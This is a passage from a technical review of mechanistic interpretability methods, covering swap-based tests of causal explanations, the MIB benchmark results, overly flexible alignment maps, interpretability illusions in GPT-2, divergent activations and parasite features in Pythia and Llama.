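Méloux and colleagues confirmed the 1/p pattern with Tracr networks that rank between 2 and 15 numbers. The broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens for one in ℓ random sequences of length ℓ. They calculated that detecting the error 95% of the time should take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and their measurements followed that line. The number needed depended on how rare the error was, even as the networks grew.

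These numbers are much smaller than the 18,400 swaps needed to estimate IIA to within one percentage point, because detecting an error is easier than measuring how often errors occur. Méloux and colleagues also had a valid explanation to compare with each broken one. A researcher studying a trained network doesn't have one and doesn't know p in advance.

### Finding circuits in trained language models

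No one knows the complete correct explanation of a trained language model, so benchmarks for these models score methods by the effects of interventions. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It includes fixed pairs of inputs for the interventions and a private test set. Half of the benchmark covers circuits, and the other half covers variables of a high-level model.

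For circuits, each method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the activations passing through the others with activations from a second input. It then scores the circuit on the scale that Rai and colleagues used, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of many sizes and averages the distance from 1. The table gives this average distance for three combinations of model and task, so lower is better. The last column gives results for one small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to have a known circuit for the name task, as in InterpBench. These scores measure how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest, so higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

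| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, easy science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real swaps, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
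| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients with moving inputs is the best method overall. The attribution methods clearly beat a random ranking, so their scores help to find connections that matter. Real swaps measure each connection's effect exactly, but they don't always perform best. They are slow, so Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for them, and the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

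The last column gives reason to be cautious about the others. Real swaps were the best method for GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit. Information flow routes did poorly on all three language models in the table but found the known circuit as well as the best overall method did. Results from one small network aren't enough to decide which column to trust, but a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour evidently need not contain the connections the designer built in.

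New methods have since improved the behavioural scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One successful approach averaged the rankings from several methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The gains were often small because the earlier scores were already close to zero. For Qwen on multiple-choice questions, the best distance fell from 0.05 to 0.04. The published results include no score on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether these methods are also better at finding the right connections.

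### Finding variables in trained language models

For variables, MIB builds on RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. Suppose the base input is "Paris is on the continent of" and the source input is about Tokyo. Swapping the part that supposedly holds the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base input is about the language of Paris instead, the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

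In MIB, the answer should change on half the prompts and stay the same on the other half. A swap that transfers everything about Tokyo fails when the answer should stay the same, and a swap that does nothing fails when it should change. Either would score about 50%, so a swap cannot score well just by having a large effect or none.

Another MIB task uses multiple-choice questions. The high-level model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. To separate the position from the letter, the source question has its right answer in a different position and uses different letters. The network should give the base question's letter at the source's position if the swap transfers the position, and the letter of the source's right answer if it transfers the letter.

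The next table shows the IIA for Gemma-2 at the best layer, as a percentage. The middle three methods learn which features to swap. The features are single activations in one method, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third.

| Method | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions |
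|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 93 | 88 |
| Selected single activations | 71 | 65 | 58 | 84 | 80 |
| Selected principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 81 | 81 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 65 | 70 |
| Whole representation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 77 | 74 |

DAS also ranked first for these variables in Llama. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than single activations, and for the answer position they did worse than swapping the whole representation. This counts against using these autoencoders to locate a variable the researcher has already chosen. They may still help suggest variables that nobody has thought of, but MIB doesn't test this.

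DAS has an advantage in this comparison, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. It learns its directions from the high-level model's predictions, while the autoencoders and principal components are fixed before the researcher chooses a variable. It is also trained to optimize the quantity that the benchmark measures, although it is tested on new examples. Geiger, a joint lead author of MIB, helped develop DAS. As in the BERT study, the scores cover only examples that the language model answered correctly.

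The comparison doesn't include probes, so it doesn't show how swapping along a probe's direction would rank. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may not have the variable being tested. This could be why every method did poorly on a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition.

One team in the 2025 competition submitted two methods for finding variables and, according to Arad and colleagues, improved the scores substantially by using fewer dimensions and non-linear maps. But non-linear maps can fit wrong explanations, and even linear maps carry some of this risk. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found that they could pass swap tests by connecting directions that the network doesn't normally use together. DAS's first place on MIB therefore shows that it is good at finding directions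 that control the output as predicted, but not that the network itself uses those directions in the same way.

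## Alignment maps flexible enough to fit any explanation

Before running swaps, a researcher has to decide which alignment maps to allow. Without a map, swaps miss variables spread over several units. Rotations can find these, but they assume the network stores each variable along straight directions.

A rotation can't always separate the pieces of information a network stores. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of the activations stored each symbol's identity, and their size stored its position in the list. If a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along one line, so no rotation could separate them. The paper reports no known case of this in a large pretrained language model, but there may be some.

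A non-linear alignment map with enough freedom can itself perform the computation that the researcher credits to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the resulting choice between linear maps, which may miss variables that the network uses, and unrestricted maps, which can find variables that it doesn't use.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

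Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, a network passes every swap test for any high-level model of its task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
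- The network has room for the high-level model's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, rounding errors aside, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network adds three digits using the hidden units h1 = x, h2 = y and h3 = x + y + z, and its output is h3. An absurd high-level model first computes M = x × y and then outputs M − xy + x + y + z. On ordinary inputs, M and xy cancel, which leaves the correct sum. The network never multiplies anything, and aligning M with h1 gives an IIA of only 5.7%. The following map raises it to 100%:

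1. Give each input a serial number, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3), and set all three new coordinates to that number. The base (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123, 123), and the source (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457, 457).
2. Align M with the first coordinate. The swap turns the base into (457, 123, 123), which no ordinary input produces, so the map is free to translate it into any unused activations.
3. Work out what the high-level model predicts. M is now 4 × 5 = 20, so the output is 20 − 2 + 6 = 24.
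4. Translate (457, 123, 123) back into activations that make the network output 24, such as h1 = 457.5, h2 = 123.5 and h3 = 24. The values of h1 and h2 only have to be different for every swap, so that the map stays invertible.

The map contains the answer to every swap, and the network only copies h3 to the output. Counting only impactful pairs wouldn't reveal this, because 94.3% of the pairs are impactful and the network passes the test on all of them.

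The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. Unused activations never run out, even with infinitely many inputs, because any activations that clearly produce the required output are surrounded by a small region that produces the same output. This region contains more points than any list of swaps can use up.

### Learned maps and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of swaps. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and scored them on new swaps. Their non-linear map was a RevNet, a neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output.

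The network tested on hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, IIA for the two-equality model fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the network stops storing the equalities in an accessible form there. With a RevNet as the alignment map, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so the results no longer showed where this change occurs. The RevNet also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

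For the model that stores the first object's identity, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of learned map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The RevNet could fit 1,000 training swaps for this model with over 99% accuracy, but could not do the same with 1.28 million.

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The RevNet reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models, which can't do the task. It also found alignments in the two smallest models, which still couldn't do the task after training. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while the linear map's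 IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely.

The most informative experiment used networks with a known mechanism. Let P, Q and R each represent whether the objects in a different pair are equal. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer through different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make networks follow one formula, then tested the networks for both. The table gives approximate IIA at the second layer. A network that never responded to swaps would score about 0.5.

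| Formula the network follows | Right formula, linear map | Wrong formula, linear map | Wrong formula, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 1.00 | 0.75 | nearly 1 |
| Q and (P or R) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The linear map gives the right formula a higher IIA in both cases, but the RevNet gives the right and wrong formulas about the same IIA. A high IIA from an unrestricted map is therefore no reason to prefer one high-level model to another. A paper that reports IIA should also state the map's type and size, and the IIA that the same map reaches on an untrained network and for a rival explanation.

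### The parallel with probes

Researchers had the same argument about probes after Hewitt and Liang showed that a large probe could learn random tags. Sutter and colleagues point out that probing researchers proposed several remedies, such as control tasks and plots of accuracy against probe complexity, but never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

The problem is arguably worse for alignment maps. A probe only reads the activations, so an overly powerful one still finds information that is present in some form. An alignment map also writes new activations, so it can create the effect on the output that the swap was supposed to reveal. Researchers turned to swaps because probes couldn't show that a network uses a concept, but if the map is too flexible, a successful swap doesn't show this either.

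### Several explanations for one network

Rival explanations can also pass for reasons other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

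More than one causal model can sometimes fit a network without causing a problem, as with the left-equality and two-equality models. But the two formulas with P, Q and R describe different steps, so a researcher who finds that both fit has not learned which steps the network follows.

The trivial explanation of a circuit, the circuit itself, also passes every swap test because the two sides being compared are identical. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses this case to show that the allowed alignments affect which circuits count as implementing an explanation. If a circuit is its own explanation and only one alignment is allowed, no other circuit counts. If the explanation has no internal steps and every alignment is allowed, every circuit that does the task counts. A perfect score is possible at both extremes, so it doesn't measure how informative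 an explanation is.

The same paper tests only whether two networks share an explanation, so it doesn't have to choose one. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the variants' representations reveal which network each variant came from. In one test, the networks followed six known programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, programs that sort the list scored an average of 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with programs that count. This method can help a researcher extend an explanation of a small model to a larger one, but someone still has to explain the small model.

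### Inputs that never separate the causes

A wrong explanation can also pass because the test inputs are too narrow. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It copies a to a hidden unit m, copies m to the output, and ignores b. A researcher tests a high-level model in which b determines m and m determines the output, but uses only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model passes because a and b are equal in both inputs.

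This explanation passes perfectly without any alignment map. On both inputs, m and the output equal b, and setting m to 0 or 1 has the same effect in the network and the high-level model. But b has no effect on the network's output. On the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1, while the explanation predicts 0.

One response is to restrict the explanation to cases where a = b. Its predictions are then correct, but the cause it gives is still wrong. Testing more inputs doesn't guarantee a solution either, because for any finite list of inputs, someone could build a network that matches the explanation on all of them but not on another input.

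It is more useful to choose inputs that separate the plausible causes. If the subject of every test sentence is also its first noun, swaps between those sentences can't show which of the two the network tracks. A sentence that begins "Near the keys, the boy" would separate them.

### Explanations where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

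*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this with some success.

A correction should remove the correlations, but the probe's success may not be due to chance. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe may classify the reviews correctly, but its success isn't evidence of what BERT has learned.

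The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. With probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. The paper also suggests other baselines:

- **Randomising one block of layers** tests whether the result depends on what those layers learned.
- **Rotating the representation at random** tests claims about individual units. It is no test of an ordinary linear probe, which can adapt to any rotation.
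- **Using a partly trained network** shows whether the result appears before the network can do the task.

### How well the remedies work

Experiments give some support for limiting the map to rotations or other linear maps, since linear maps favoured the right formula in both networks with a known mechanism. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their inclination towards linear maps. The wrong formulas still scored well above 0.5, and on Pythia the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have supplied part of the answer. Spurious features like those Sutter and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* are another risk.

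Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained Pythia model but stayed perfect on the trained one. This is good evidence that the RevNet's success on the untrained model depended on names it had seen in training.

However, the original test sentences were also new, and the untrained models still passed. In the equality tasks, untrained networks scored over 80% on fresh random numbers. New inputs therefore help only if they differ in whatever way the map relies on, which may be hard to guess. They also didn't help distinguish the two formulas, since the RevNet passed for both on new inputs.

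A comparison with random networks would have shown that the 100% score on Pythia was meaningless. But a wrong explanation can still pass this comparison. On the formula task, untrained networks often scored just above 0.8 with a RevNet, while trained networks scored nearly 1 for the wrong formula. A stricter baseline is a network trained to do the same task in a different way, although building one requires a specific rival explanation.

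No single remedy is enough, but each catches different errors. A high IIA is far better evidence when the alignment map is linear, works on inputs deliberately chosen to differ from those used to fit it, and scores much higher than it does on random networks and for rival explanations.

### Does a flexible map still explain something?

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction on philosophical grounds in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple accounts are trivial because they put so few limits on the mapping between physical and computational states that almost any system would carry out any computation. Later accounts added causal requirements to avoid this, but the theorem about alignment maps suggests that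 those requirements aren't enough.

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose the principle "no computation without abstraction", which holds that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after some invertible change of variables. They accept that the theorem makes this condition easy to meet, but argue that this may be an advantage, because each map shows how to control the network through concepts that people understand, one variable at a time. On one influential view, explaining something means showing how to control it. They are therefore inclined to treat the condition as sufficient for implementation, not just necessary.

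In one of their own examples, a circuit for hierarchical equality stores in D1 whether the first pair is equal, but computes the final answer, D2, directly from all four objects. If we define "the second pair is equal" as "D1 and D2 agree", the circuit counts as implementing the two-step model even though nothing uses D1. Suppose both pairs are equal, and an experimenter wants to make only the first pair unequal. The experimenter has to change both D1 and D2, the answer itself, from True to False.

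This is a trivial form of control, since anyone can change an answer by overwriting it. The serial-number map does the same when it writes 24 into h3. Some maps may also be too complicated to use in practice, and Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that this would weaken the case for calling them explanations.

They also accept that many people would deny that the circuit with D1 and D2 implements the two-step model, and they suggest that this intuition comes from what we want to predict. If a child solves the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the child to cope with new objects, such as arrows pointing up or down, but we have no reason to expect this of a system that computes the answer in one step.

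Geiger, Harding and Icard think control is enough for a fixed set of behaviour. They conclude that predicting behaviour on new inputs requires a map that reflects how the system itself works, which may mean linear maps for neural networks and something else for brains. This concedes most of what the critics want, because researchers usually hope an explanation will apply beyond the inputs they tested. It also gives Geiger, Harding and Icard a way to check a choice of map. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict when language models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

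## Swaps that produce an effect the network does not normally have

Even a linear alignment map can make a part of a network pass a swap test when the network doesn't use that part. The network that Geiger and colleagues built to test probes is a simple example. Its hidden units are h1 = x + y, h2 = x + y + z and h3 = z, and its output is h2, so swapping h1 alone has no effect. (The calculation that follows is this reference's own.)

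Describe the first two units by the coordinates h1 and h2 − h1, and align S in C+ with the first coordinate.

| | h1 | h2 − h1 | Output (h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Base after swapping the first coordinate | 9 | 3 | 12 |

C+ also predicts 9 + 3 = 12. The second coordinate is always z, so every swap gives the source's x + y plus the base's z, and the IIA rises from 6.7% to 100%.

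The swap works because translating back into units recovers h2 by adding the two coordinates, so changing the first coordinate also changes h2. The map therefore reads the sum from h1, which does not affect the network's output, and writes it into h2, which does.

No rotation can do this in the same network, because a rotation has to read and write along the same directions. With a rotation, the swap adds P(s − b) to the base, where P = RᵀR is the swap's projection matrix. Let the output unit's row of P be (q, p, r), so that p is its diagonal entry. If x + y differs by ΔS between the inputs and z differs by Δz, the output changes by

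qΔS + p(ΔS + Δz) + rΔz.

C+ predicts a change of ΔS. For a swap to match this prediction on every pair, q must be 1 − p and r must be −p. A projection matrix of this kind is symmetric and equal to its own square, which also requires q² + p² + r² = p. Substituting gives 3p² − 3p + 1 = 0, which has no real solution, so no swap can match the prediction on every pair, however many directions it covers.

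### The interpretability illusion

Rotations can go wrong in other networks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- u1 = x, which has no effect on the output
- u2 = 0 for every input, although changing it would affect the output
- u3 = x
- output = 2·u2 + u3

The signal goes through u3. Suppose we instead swap along the direction halfway between u1 and u2, with a base of 1 and a source of 5. This changes u1 from 1 to 3 and u2 from 0 to 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped u3. The swap uses information from u1, a disconnected direction, to change the output through u2, a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

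They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. Earlier research had found that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 contributes little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 activations, which a weight matrix reduces to 768 numbers. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activations along them doesn't affect the MLP's output.

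Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, with the share of answers that changed in brackets. When a swap removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average, as intended.

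| Swap | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| All activations at that location | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so its "null space" here is whatever the three main name-copying heads can't read.)

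The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream's direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that had an even stronger effect on the model's preference. Random weights were not trained to pass on information about names, so this is good evidence that the search can create an effect by itself.

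Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts of a model. This may also explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing one MLP layer's weights, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that, in the middle layers, these edits are nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that the intervention depends on the direction's null-space part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores a fact.

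### Is using the null space a fault?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a faithful direction can also have a null-space part. Inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, which can include directions that later weights ignore.

Their example is u3 in the copying network. Changes to u2 and u3 can cancel out in the output, so u3's direction, (0, 0, 1), is partly in the null space. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full change. The test would therefore reject the unit that carries the signal.

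The 20% figure depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues in effect do rescale it, because they swap along the direction of the remaining part. Rescaling restores the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. It also restores the full output for the illusory direction, because this network has only one direction at right angles to the null space. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than u3 does. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions here, which supports the broader objection that reliance on the null space doesn't by itself make a direction unfaithful.

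Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They see a swap that changed only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. The other measure can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but leaves the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if swapping it consistently removes half of the preference.

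The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups agree on the measurements but disagree about what makes a direction illusory. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the copying network's hidden units can exchange the roles of the real and illusory directions. Their distinction between the two assumes that model parts such as heads and MLP layers are meaningful units of explanation. For GPT-2, they can support this assumption with the results from swapping the whole MLP and from using random weights. The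 argument about null spaces doesn't address either result.

### Activations that no input produces

In the copying network, every input gives u1 = u3 and u2 = 0. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping u3 gives (1, 0, 5), and swapping along the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1). No input produces either set of activations. This doesn't matter for the u3 swap, because u3 differs only from u1, which has no effect on the output. The swap along the illusory direction makes u2 nonzero, which no input does.

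Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such activations divergent and separate harmless cases from "pernicious" ones. Divergence is hard to avoid. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the disc. Swapping coordinates between points in a convex region always gives a point in that region only if the region is a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found divergence in language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS.

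One example of harmful divergence involves a network that sums three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network predicts class A if the total is positive and class B otherwise.

| Input to the three units | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
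| First B plus the average difference between A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the same difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both interventions change B to A. One acts through unit 1, as a natural input might, and the other through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The outputs alone don't distinguish them.

An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. After the intervention through unit 3, the answer becomes C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas for natural inputs it has to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values would not notice the change.

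Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, a change in an MLP's null space can't affect a claim about the model's output, but it could affect a claim about what individual weights contribute.

Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training. The penalty grows with the distance between the swapped activations and the average of natural activations with the predicted variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes that were not in training. The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out.

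Even if a swap leaves natural-looking activations, its effect doesn't show that the network normally uses the swapped value. In the adding network at the start of this section, the swap leaves h1 = 9, h2 = 12 and h3 = 3, which are the activations that the input (4, 5, 3) produces. Every other swap with that map also leaves activations that some input produces. There is therefore no divergence to detect, even though the network doesn't use h1.

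### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues give a general account of this problem. It involves two directions in a representation:

- **A discriminative direction** separates inputs by some property, such as whether a sentence's subject is male or female.
- **A steering direction** changes a particular output when the activations move along it, for example from "is" to "are".

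A discriminative direction distinguishes values of a property, and a steering direction changes the output. A parasite feature connects the two when the network processes them independently. The alignment map reads the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction and writes it along the steering direction, so the swap changes the output as if the property controlled it.

Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this perfectly under three conditions. First, moving far enough along the steering direction must determine the output. Second, the discriminative direction must leave a clear gap between the two classes of input. Third, the spread within each class must be small enough compared with that gap and with the distance to the steering thresholds. The two directions can't be parallel, but they can be at right angles and represent unrelated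 things.

The third condition matters because the map multiplies differences along the discriminative direction. Suppose one class lies between −1.1 and −0.9 on that direction and the other between 0.9 and 1.1. All activations are close to 0 on the steering direction, and the output changes when an activation goes above 1 or below −1 there. If the map multiplies differences by 3, a swap between classes moves activations by at least 5.4 along the steering direction, which changes the output. A swap within a class moves them by at most 0.6, so the output stays the same.

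The proof also requires that the network give the same answer as the high-level model on ordinary inputs. A perfect IIA always requires this too, but Sutter and colleagues don't list it as a condition.

They prove a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify the difference between the classes, so they must already be far enough apart to cross the steering threshold. The activations within each class must also vary little along both directions. A rotation is therefore a safer choice of map, but it can still produce an effect the network does not normally have.

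### Gender and verb number in Pythia

To show that parasite features occur in trained models, Sutter and colleagues tested an explanation they knew was wrong. In the high-level model, a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one, so "are" should follow "the woman next to the counter".

They used Pythia-1B, which handles gender and number agreement well. Their alignment map first rotates the representation and then applies a linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates. They trained this map with DAS on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others. Swapping one coordinate changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs as the absurd explanation predicts. Plain rotations also had some effect, but a less consistent one.

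In Qwen2-1.5B, the best of these maps multiplied the odds of the predicted kind of verb by about 17, compared with 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 12 and 13, so the extra flexibility made no difference there.

Ruling out this explanation requires no swaps, because all the subjects are singular and Pythia normally gives singular verbs for women as well as men. The experiment still shows that a swap can change the output through a connection that the map created.

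### Carrying the one in Llama

A more serious case is an explanation that a researcher might believe. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1, and carries one to the tens. The MIB benchmark proposed that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for this carry. The model gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but the variable couldn't be found using rotations.

If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping the carry variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained their slightly more flexible map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others, and it succeeded where rotations had failed. By the usual standard, this would be evidence that Llama carries the one and that rotations were too restrictive to show it.

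Three further results count against that conclusion. At layer 20, where the swaps worked best, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane formed by the map's two coordinates and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of the plane, while the answer changed along the other. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia, singular inputs lay in the region that produced singular verbs and plural inputs in the region that produced plural verbs.

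Next, they removed the whole plane from the representation. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. About 45% of pairs of final digits need a carry, so losing a variable the model depended on should have caused far more errors.

Finally, they trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1 instead of 10, and did the same for each number up to 9. Each of these maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. Carrying in addition never changes an answer by 3, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses this direction to carry.

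Llama may still have a carry variable, since the model could represent it non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues note. The experiments are evidence against the plane that the map found, but not against every explanation that involves carrying.

### Follow-up checks and what they miss

The checks on Llama are useful after any successful swap test, especially one with a linear map. Each check can fail, and some of the failures are easy to see in the adding network with output h2.

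One check is to remove a part and measure how much the network's accuracy drops. Setting h1 to zero leaves this network's output unchanged, which correctly shows that h1 is unused. But if we set the first coordinate of the linear map to zero, h2 becomes z and the output is usually wrong. The check should therefore remove the direction that the map reads, in the network's original coordinates. Even then, a backup copy can hide real use, and Sutter and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on a small drop in accuracy alone. They couldn't run the check on the gender task because Pythia doesn't perform that task.

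Mapping the output across the subspace can reveal the problem, but the choice of coordinates can hide it. In the adding network, a map over h1 and h2 shows the output changing only with h2, while a map over h1 and h2 − h1 shows it changing with both. A linear transformation can also change the angles between directions, which makes a right angle less informative. Many points on the map may be divergent, so the outputs there may not reflect normal behaviour.

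Grant and colleagues suggest several ways to compare the swapped activations with natural ones, such as measuring the distance to the nearest natural activations or how well a mixture of nearby ones reproduces the swapped activations. These measures can detect a dormant direction like u2, but they also flag harmless divergence and miss parasite features whose steering direction is active on ordinary inputs. Mixtures can also be misleading. In the network with classes A and B, the point halfway between the two natural A inputs scores zero, which means B.

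Researchers can test a score by also scoring a deliberately absurd explanation. For example, a high-level model could compute M = x + y and then output 10M − 9x − 9y + z. This gives the right sum on ordinary inputs, but changing M by 1 changes the output by 10. In the adding network, this model also passes every swap with the coordinates h1 and h2 − 10·h1. If the absurd explanation scores as well as the sensible one, the score is weak evidence for either. The sensible one may still be true, since a similar map makes the absurd model pass in the original adding network, which does use h1. If the absurd explanation fails, a less obvious wrong one might still pass.

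For MLP layers, the experiments on GPT-2 suggest two more comparisons: swapping the whole layer, and repeating the search with random weights in that layer. Swapping the whole layer can miss real variables whose effects cancel out. Testing a swap in contexts that weren't used to find it is also worthwhile, although no one can test every context.

### Directions found by probes

The same caution applies when researchers move activations along a probe's direction and look for a change in the output. Sutter and colleagues point out that a direction that a probe finds for one property could happen to steer an unrelated output.

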